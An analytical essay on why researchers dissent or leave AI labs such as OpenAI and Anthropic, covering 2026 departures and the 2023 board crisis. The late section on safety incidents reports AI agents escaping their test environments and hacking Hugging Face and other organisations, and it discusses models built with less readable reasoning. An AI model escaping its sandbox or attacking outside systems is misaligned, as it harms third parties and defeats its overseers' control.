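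There is little sign of personal rivalry, and none of these accounts suggests that Tworek wanted Pachocki's job. The two had once been on the same side of a similar argument. In his June interview, Chen recalled that when OpenAI began its work on reasoning, people asked why they should bother "when you have a machine that works". He credited Pachocki and Sutskever, among others, with the conviction to continue. Tworek could fairly argue that one of OpenAI's biggest successes had also begun as a doubtful bet, though Pachocki could answer that most such bets fail and the company can't fund them all. Someone had to decide, and Pachocki's view prevailed because he was chief scientist.

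The dispute probably began before the code red, since Tworek left within weeks of the announcement and a series of refused appeals had most likely started earlier. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek says risky basic research is no longer possible at a company that puts measures such as user growth first.

Other researchers had similar complaints. Those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or got too little compute to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because managers considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said that life outside the central teams was becoming "increasingly political", as one would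 expect when researchers need allies to get their ideas tested fairly.

Chen rejected this account, telling the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research was still central to OpenAI and took up most of its compute, with hundreds of projects proposed by the researchers themselves. He and the critics could both be right. For example, if a lab spent 60% of its compute on research, and nine-tenths of that on language models, most of its compute would go to research but only 6% to research on anything else. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI divides its compute without a breakdown from the company. Chen's remarks in June about focusing on fewer bets and directing compute more closely give the critics some support.

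### The executives who left from April 2026

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counted at least 11 senior people who left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026, and two more who changed roles, in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). More left in August. The table draws on that article, Infobae, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

| Who left | Job | Month | Reason given or reported |
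| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidji Simo | second to Altman; ran products and business | July | health; stayed as an adviser |
| Srinivas Narayanan | technology chief for business applications | April | time with his parents (Infobae); product plans (智东西) |
| Kevin Weil | head of OpenAI for Science | April | OpenAI merged his team into Codex |
| Bill Peebles | head of Sora | April | OpenAI cut back its video work |
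| Joanne Jang | head of OpenAI Labs | April | hardware lost priority (智东西's inference) |
| Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan | leaders of the Stargate data-centre project | April | joined Meta after building slowed |
| Brad Lightcap | chief operating officer until April | August | starting a company |
| Denise Dresser | chief revenue officer | August | OpenAI replaced her |
| Joshua Achiam | chief futurist | July | wants to work on AI safety outside frontier labs |
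| Johannes Heidecke | head of safety systems | July | none reported; OpenAI was reorganising its safety teams |
| Sandhini Agarwal | former leader of safety teams | July | none reported |
| Chloé Bakalar | head of ethics | August | none reported |

Most of these departures are weak evidence about whether growth or rivalry causes conflict. Simo had been ill for a long time. Lightcap said publicly that he had confidence in OpenAI. OpenAI may have replaced Dresser simply because its sales strategy changed. One of Axios' unnamed sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, but people still at a company have reason to describe former colleagues that way.

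The closed and merged projects are more relevant. Simo, who had joined in 2025, cut back what OpenAI called side projects and closed the Sora app. In his farewell note, Peebles warned against focusing only on what matters most, and wrote that a research lab needs a variety of work to last. This disagreement about research direction is close to Tworek's complaint.

Weil's case fits rivalry for status better than the other cases do. He was chief product officer when Simo, a prominent recruit, arrived in an overlapping job and took over much of his work. In October 2025 he gave up the post to run OpenAI for Science, a team of about ten people, and six months later OpenAI merged that team into Codex. He ended up with much less influence, but there is no public record of a quarrel between him and Simo. A company short of compute might also have closed a small science project whoever ran it.

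Four of the people in the table worked on safety or ethics, but they did not necessarily leave over safety. Achiam's plans suggest he thought he could do more elsewhere. Bakalar had argued that no one person should be an AI company's "moral centre", which isn't an accusation against Altman. Axios cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams was messy and came just as its models were escaping their test environments and hacking outside systems. That timing suggests safety could have been a factor, but the accounts don't mention any of the four naming a decision that went against them, as Leike did.

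The clearest dispute about compute in 2026 involved Sarah Friar, who was still OpenAI's chief financial officer. She had doubts about Altman's plan to spend $600 billion over five years, and wasn't sure OpenAI would need so many servers or could afford them if revenue slowed. Altman then began leaving her out of some conversations about money, including one with a major investor about server spending. 智东西 takes this from The Information, whose sources are unnamed. If the sources are right, a plan for very fast growth caused a dispute between two senior executives.

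### Whether a smaller lab would have avoided these disputes

A smaller lab has fewer teams asking for compute, but it usually has less compute to give them. Fortune (2026) suggested that new labs' lack of large computing clusters may have contributed to the departures from Thinking Machines, though a former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that money mattered more. If OpenAI's business had grown more slowly, it would have had fewer users to serve, but also less revenue and probably less investment to spend on chips.

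Tworek may avoid another standoff at Core Automation, mainly because the people who join him already want to look for new learning methods. Axios (2026) reported that the company has recruited from Google DeepMind and Anthropic and is trying to raise up to $500 million. The same dispute could recur if two of the recruits back different methods and the company can afford only one large test.

The Superalignment dispute depended even less on OpenAI's size. A lab of 100 people could make the same vague promise of compute and then break it. A written quarterly schedule for the team's compute would probably have helped more than a smaller staff, though Leike would still have disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities.

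## What scarce researchers can do when they disagree

An employee who loses an argument at work usually drops it, because leaving would be worse for her than losing. Leike and Tworek, who both lost arguments over computing power at OpenAI, could leave more easily. Leike soon had a job at Anthropic, and Tworek started a company. People who can leave that easily also have more influence while they stay, so outsiders may hear about disagreements in AI labs that would stay private elsewhere.

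### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, a dissatisfied member can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but managers may never learn why people left. Managers learn what is wrong when members object, but objecting takes effort and may achieve nothing.

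If leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers most likely to force an improvement had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses. But if nobody can leave, managers can ignore complaints. Complaints therefore work best when people could leave but would rather not. Hirschman used "loyalty" for the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try to change things first.

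A small formula, which isn't Hirschman's own, shows when a threat to leave should work. Suppose staying is worth u₀ to a researcher if the company keeps a policy she dislikes and u₁ if it drops the policy. Her outside option, meaning her best alternative to staying, is worth x. She will carry out her threat only if x > u₀, and a concession will keep her only if u₁ > x. So the threat can work only when

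u₀ < x < u₁,

and when losing her would cost the company more than the concession. Take u₀ = 10 and u₁ = 14. If x is 8, she is bluffing. If x is 12, the company has a reason to give way. If x is 16, she will leave whatever it does, so it gains nothing by conceding.

Fame raises x and makes losing her worse for the lab. It doesn't change u₁ − u₀, which measures how much she minds the policy. Fame could therefore make a disagreement effective, and her exit newsworthy, without creating the disagreement. But it may also lead to some objections, because someone who expects to be heard may object to things that a colleague with less influence would tolerate.

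Two of Hirschman's other points fit AI labs well. He discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters and discounted what they said. A lab that welcomes debate could likewise tolerate its critics without listening to them. He also noted that leaving doesn't protect anyone from a harm that affects everybody. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in the same danger after resigning, so she has a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and keep arguing in public.

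### What rivals and investors will pay

The best-known pay offers date from 2025, and Meta disputed several of them. That June, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, because only a few senior people had received offers on that scale and the money wasn't a signing bonus. The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years.

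ynet's $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch's package is the most doubtful. The Wall Street Journal reported it in August 2025 as the most he could earn over at least six years, and only if he received top bonuses and Meta's share price rose exceptionally. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), put pay packages for the most elite researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars and added that some researchers also get favourable vesting schedules. Unvested shares raise u₀ and u₁ equally, because a researcher who stays keeps them whether or not the policy changes. If her shares vest early, she loses less money by leaving, so her threat to leave is more credible.

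Funding from investors is another outside option. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. In January 2026 The Information reported that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for Core Automation, while Axios reported up to $500 million. Few researchers could raise that much, so if outside options alone caused dissent, most of the dissenters in 2026 should have been star researchers.

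### The resignations and the letter of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February and warned that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at the company. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned two days later in a New York Times essay, objecting to the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Her resignation is better evidence of conflict because she named a decision she opposed.

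On 28 July, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) also lists Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and reports that there were more than 1,200 signers a day later.

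Most signers can't have been stars. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copies a list of 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, and an anonymous signer gets no benefit from a famous name. OpenAI employees eventually contributed 394 signatures, equal to about 9% of the company's staff in July. In 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, six of them anonymously, The Hill reported. Headcount alone can't explain the 87-fold increase in signers, since OpenAI grew only about 4.5-fold between May 2024 and July 2026.

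However, the signers of the two letters wanted different things. The 2024 signers asked their employers to stop using agreements that barred criticism, which set them against management. The 2026 signers addressed the government, and OpenAI issued a statement of support, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee who signs the same statement as the chief scientist isn't necessarily dissenting. The 2026 letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI was widespread, but much weaker evidence of internal conflict.

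Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September came closer to a revolt. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates his post about it to Monday the 7th, while *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) gives Tuesday. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

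Two colleagues who kept their jobs endorsed much of this. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than humans to do what humans intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. All three shared the fear, but Coxon thought it was a reason to leave, while the other two evidently thought they could do more good by staying.

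Coxon became prominent by resigning, although the endorsements from two team leaders presumably helped. His post drew tens of millions of views, according to ynet. It also reports that he gave up his shares two months before they would have vested, which is the opposite of what the money explanation predicts.

### Researchers and OpenAI's politics

Curi provides the best evidence that scarce researchers can change a lab's decisions, describing a small group of them who challenged executives. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

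OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has a lot of internal debate, "and that's a good thing", but that its policy positions ultimately follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. Each side's account flatters it, since researchers like to think that they changed the company's mind, and the company would rather be seen responding to evidence than to pressure from its staff. Curi's sources close to the companies said instead that executives had accepted some regulation as inevitable, given the political backlash against AI, and wanted to shape it.

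Brockman's donation is the most convincing example because it links a specific complaint to a specific change. OpenAI could have supported the bills for several reasons. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Hirschman would expect voice to work this way when exit is easy, since researchers don't need to threaten to leave if executives already know who could.

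### The three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with three people who had mishandled sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) named them, citing the Wall Street Journal, as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently posted about AI safety. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

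They had been arguing that labs shouldn't build models whose reasoning people can't read. Reasoning models write out their steps, which lets researchers look for signs of misbehaviour. In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni says he proposed that companies agree not to build less readable designs and discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Pachocki had publicly expressed a similar worry. The disagreement that ended in dismissal seems to have been more about what employees could tell outsiders than about the danger of unreadable reasoning.

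On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Balesni said the investigators suspected the source was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. They asked to see the three researchers' messages to him on the app Signal, and found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. All four denied leaking anything.

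OpenAI said the Signal messages weren't the only reason for the firings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its research leaders, who wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". The company gave no details. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Wang said OpenAI had told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail. OpenAI's spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear why it dismissed her.

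The leak and the critical posts both came within about a month of the dismissals, so the timing doesn't show the reason for them. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter without any reported punishment, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI tolerates dissent, since the company had endorsed the letter. Without OpenAI's findings, outsiders can't tell whether it was punishing dissent, enforcing a reasonable rule or doing some of both.

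The case shows a limit to researchers' power. Balesni helped found a safety organisation, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, so all three could presumably find other work. But being able to find other work offers researchers little protection when the company wants them to leave. OpenAI's managers apparently thought that keeping the three, and risking another leak about its designs, would do the company more harm than losing them.

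Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. The three have a stake in the dispute, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports OpenAI's reply that it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers. No federal law specific to AI protected employees. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that a bill to protect people who report dangers at AI companies, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in early November.

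The three had also urged OpenAI to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of Altman's promise, and notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. Pressure from the three may have helped, but Altman had made the promise before they lost their jobs.

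### Whether safety incidents caused the dissent

The most serious rival explanation is that dissent rose in 2026 because the models did alarming things. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April.

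| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Dissent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 February | | Sharma resigns |
| 11 February | | Hitzig resigns |
| Months before July | | two OpenAI employees reportedly warn executives about testing |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
| 28 July | | "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | |
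| 26 August | METR reports on the Hugging Face attack | |
| 7 or 8 September | | Coxon resigns |
| 3 October | | David Robinson criticises OpenAI after resigning |

Several people explicitly linked their dissent to the incidents. According to Hindustan Times, METR's report shocked Coxon, who resigned days later. Marks cited models that had hacked into real companies. Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error guarantees failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). People without famous names also joined in, which fits this explanation better than it fits rivalry among stars.

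But the incidents can't have started all of the dissent. Sharma and Hitzig left five months before the Hugging Face attack. Before any of the incidents became public, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had also signed a letter on limits to military AI, in a dispute over what governments could use the models for (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The July letter came only 12 days after the disclosure and was about automated AI research, not hacking. Its organisers may have begun work earlier, and the attack may then have made signatures easier to collect.

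The House Democrats cited a New York Times report that the two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the two employees objected privately before the attack and failed to persuade the executives, and their objection carried more weight after it.

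It also suggests an indirect role for growth. Pressure to ship on time may have contributed to both the incident and the dissent that followed, but that pressure comes from competitors and customers, not from hiring. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Robinson, who after three and a half years was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He blamed the pace of launches, not the newcomers, for leaving too little room for care.

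Some of the apparent rise after July may come from reporters covering departures they would have ignored in March, since resignations over safety had become bigger news. The increase is probably real, though, because it includes current employees criticising their own companies in public, which was rare before.

### When leaving makes a lab calmer

Conflict inside a lab can also fall when employees can easily leave. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 employees oppose its strategy, and each year half of the opponents leave but only a tenth of the others do. If the lab hires nobody, after two years 5 opponents remain among about 70 employees. Their share has fallen from 20% to 7%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

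Ivan Vendrov's resignation from Anthropic is a small example of how a researcher can respond to disagreement. He joined in a junior role in 2022 and came to think the company was giving too much priority to commercial uses such as automated customer support. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* quotes his later recollection that "I can't win any of the arguments". He resigned in April 2023, before any of his shares had vested. He doesn't describe a feud, and he found the leaders could be receptive to criticism. But Anthropic lost someone who disagreed with its strategy, which presumably left his former colleagues slightly more in agreement with one another. Vendrov reconstructed much of this from memory and warned readers not to treat it as a description of the whole company.

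The Amodeis' departure in 2020 had a similar effect on a larger scale, turning an argument inside OpenAI into competition between two companies. Around the start of December 2026, Vie McCoy resigned from OpenAI to work full-time on Coevolution, an initiative to help humans and AI develop together. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा* reports that McCoy had come to feel that OpenAI's work wasn't helping to prevent a future in which people lose control of their lives to machines. The enthusiastic response to a conference McCoy was organising also encouraged the decision, so an attractive alternative may have mattered as much as the disagreement.

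Researchers can put great pressure on management by threatening to leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Those who leave quietly, one at a time, put little pressure on it. Anthropic may see more of these quiet departures now that it has gone public. It listed on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and employees who stayed for the money will find it easier to leave once they can sell their shares. If the unhappiest leave first, Anthropic could have fewer arguments even as it loses many people that year.

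## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The conflict over Altman's dismissal, which led OpenAI's employees to threaten to follow him to Microsoft, is the best documented at any AI lab. Musk's lawsuit against the company has since made public texts, memos and sworn testimony from people on both sides. Some of the documents predate the dismissal, so they are good evidence of whether growth or prominent leaders caused it.

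### Five days

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

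The directors announced Altman's removal the next day. In the statement OpenAI (2023) published, they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he left the company the same day. Pachocki, then director of research, and two others were also leaving, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

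The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's sworn account of the weekend. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles quickly ended the proposal. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

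By then Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, by Field's count. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed as well. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, so at least 97% of them signed. (The headcount is approximate, but even if the true figure was 800, the share was 94%.)

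On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Altman returned to the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, including Simo, who later became his second in command.

### Process tracing

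Researchers can't rerun November 2023 with a smaller staff or a different chief executive, but they can test explanations of it with process tracing, a method political scientists often use to study single events. They work out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then look for it.

If a dispute about safety caused Altman's dismissal, at least one director must have worried about safety beforehand. Evidence of such a worry wouldn't prove that it was the reason, but finding none would almost rule out that explanation. A message in which Sutskever asked for Altman's job would be strong evidence of rivalry, but the absence of one would mean little, because he could have wanted the job without writing it down.

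The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true).

Altman's conduct may have caused the crisis (A), or his rivals may have wanted power and used his conduct as an excuse (B). Some invented probabilities show why old documents deserve more weight than testimony in deciding between the two. A colleague calling him a liar after the dismissal might have a probability of 90% under A but perhaps 60% under B, because a rival would need to justify himself. The ratio is 1.5, which would move someone who started at even odds to only 60% for A. A complaint that a colleague wrote a year earlier and gave to Altman himself is harder to explain as an excuse. If its probability is 50% under A and 10% under B, the ratio is 5, and even odds become 83% for A.

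The directors' decision to dismiss Altman and their failure to make the dismissal last may have had different causes.

### Growth after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and did most of its rapid hiring after that. If this growth caused the crisis, the complaints about Altman should have started after the release, and long-serving employees should have taken a different side from newcomers.

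Murati's and Sutskever's concerns began before 2023, so they cannot initially have been reactions to the people OpenAI hired that year. On 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Murati wrote a list of criticisms that she apparently shared with Altman. Field quotes her as writing that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and that OpenAI tried to do everything fast because its priorities kept changing. Sutskever testified that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

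Murati's list supports a weaker version of the growth explanation. She wrote that OpenAI's most-cited goal was to reach $100 million in revenue, and that Altman didn't mind how it got there. So his ambition for growth was already straining the company before it had many customers. More hiring and a hugely popular product presumably made the strain worse, though Murati's complaint was about how he managed people.

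The staff letter is stronger evidence against the idea that growth had split the company. About half the staff were newcomers. If more than 750 of 770 people signed, fewer than 20 didn't, so even if all of them were in one group, at least roughly 94% of both newcomers and longer-serving staff signed. If new product staff and longer-serving researchers had been deeply divided over the company's leadership, many more people in one of those groups would have refused to sign.

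But signing didn't necessarily mean approving of Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed after supplying much of the case against him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever testified he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Most employees also knew little about the directors' complaints. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, so the staff can hardly have weighed the evidence and rejected it.

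The employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. Many held shares, and OpenAI was reportedly arranging for them to sell some at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. That sale would probably fall through if OpenAI fell apart, so even employees who disagreed about other things could want the company to survive until then. Microsoft's offer of jobs also meant they could threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment. The letter therefore shows that growth hadn't divided the staff over whether Altman should return, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed about the company's direction.

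The directors' statement provides no real support for the view that growth caused the crisis. They mentioned OpenAI's "dramatic growth" once, to say that the board was still responsible for the mission.

### Altman's conduct

If Altman's conduct caused the crisis, we would expect people who had dealt with him separately to describe similar behaviour. We would also expect some of them to have complained before they needed to justify dismissing him, and some to have had nothing to gain by criticising him.

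Sutskever's 52-page memo to the independent directors is the most famous evidence. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He testified that the independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots after he raised these concerns in conversation. He sent the memo as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which has not become public.

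The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also told him, based on what she had heard from Lightcap, then a senior executive at OpenAI, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever never asked Lightcap whether this was true. He named several other possible witnesses in the memo but had spoken to few if any of them about the events, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

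A reader of the memo might therefore think that half a dozen people had made the same complaint, when much of it came from one person. Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo shouldn't count as independent sources, except where Sutskever describes what Altman told him directly.

Murati's own testimony is better evidence. Under oath in 2026, she stood by her 2022 criticisms and said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she also said he had trouble deciding "big controversial things" and told people what they wanted to hear. Bloomberg Government reports that she accused Musk, not Altman, of creating chaos, but that is probably a mistake, since she complained of chaos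 under Altman in 2022, years after Musk had left. Murati now runs a competitor, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman that she did not have in September 2022.

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She gave no single cause for the dismissal, but described a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them and had heard that others were copying his dishonesty, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Both directors lost their seats when Altman returned, so they have a motive to defend their decision. Still, learning about the company's most important product from Twitter is a reasonable ground for complaint, whatever the directors thought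 of Altman personally.

Sutskever's testimony went against his financial interest. He still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also made the same accusations in 2023, so he can't have invented them for the trial.

Altman testified that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had occasionally lied (Daily Journal). Most honest people would have to say the same, so his answer is little evidence of dishonesty.

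In a blog post of 11 April 2026, Altman admitted to mistakes that included avoiding conflict during the board dispute, according to AI Directory's *Report questions Sam Altman leadership*. Murati similarly described him as putting off controversial decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear. If two executives each want to run a project and the chief executive, to avoid conflict, lets each believe the job is theirs, both will think he lied when they compare notes. He may remember only that he was trying to keep the peace. Altman and his critics could therefore agree on much of what he did and still disagree about whether he meant to deceive anyone. However, a wish to avoid conflict is a poor explanation for not telling the board about ChatGPT.

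Sutskever's memo describes a case of this kind from before the 2020 split. Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair, but he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. OpenAI was much smaller then, and Dario's quarrel was with other people, so neither the growth of 2023 nor the executives of that year can explain Sutskever's complaint about Altman.

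The trial didn't establish who was right, because the judge dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Even a verdict on whether Altman and Brockman had broken their duty to the nonprofit wouldn't have settled whether the board was right to fire Altman. The lawyers also chose which documents and testimony to present, and Musk's side wanted Altman to look dishonest.

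### Rivalry and Pachocki's promotion

Rivalry would be a good explanation if the people who moved against Altman had recently lost rank or expected to gain it once he was gone.

Sutskever fits part of this description. According to news reports in late 2023 based on unnamed insiders, Altman had promoted Pachocki that autumn to a position that rivalled Sutskever's, and Sutskever took it badly. In the memo's section on what one lawyer called "the Jakub story", Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied, had undermined both Murati and him, and had pitted Pachocki against him. When a lawyer asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki decided to leave on the day of the dismissal, which also suggests that he and Sutskever were on opposite sides.

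So there probably was some status conflict between the chief scientist and the director of research. It can't have been why Sutskever first wanted to remove Altman, because he had been considering it since at least November 2022. He said he had waited because he lacked the votes. The promotion may still have made him push harder, and his vote was essential because it turned a three-to-three split into a four-to-two majority for removing Altman.

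The importance of the promotion therefore depends on whether Sutskever would have voted the same way without it. He says he already thought firing Altman was appropriate, but few people would admit under oath to dismissing their boss over a slight. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time", which supports his account. The promotion is decent evidence that rivalry intensified the conflict, though it does little to show that rivalry caused it.

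Rivalry explains the other participants' actions less well. Sutskever didn't get Altman's job, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he asked for it. Murati did get it for two days, but she seemed reluctant, and she would presumably have tried harder to keep it if she had plotted to take over the company. Toner testified that Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati didn't tell her own team how much her complaints had influenced that decision. By Monday morning, Murati was texting Microsoft that the board was close to resigning.

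D'Angelo and McCauley weren't executives and had no obvious prospect of getting Altman's job. Toner had more at stake personally. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to inappropriate for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea at least once. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman, which suggests that the board wasn't split into two settled factions.

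Having many prominent people may have contributed to the crisis in a less direct way. A chief executive who avoids hard decisions does more damage when several strong-willed colleagues want incompatible things. If OpenAI had had one clear head of research, its chief executive would have had nobody to give a conflicting promise to.

### Disagreement about safety

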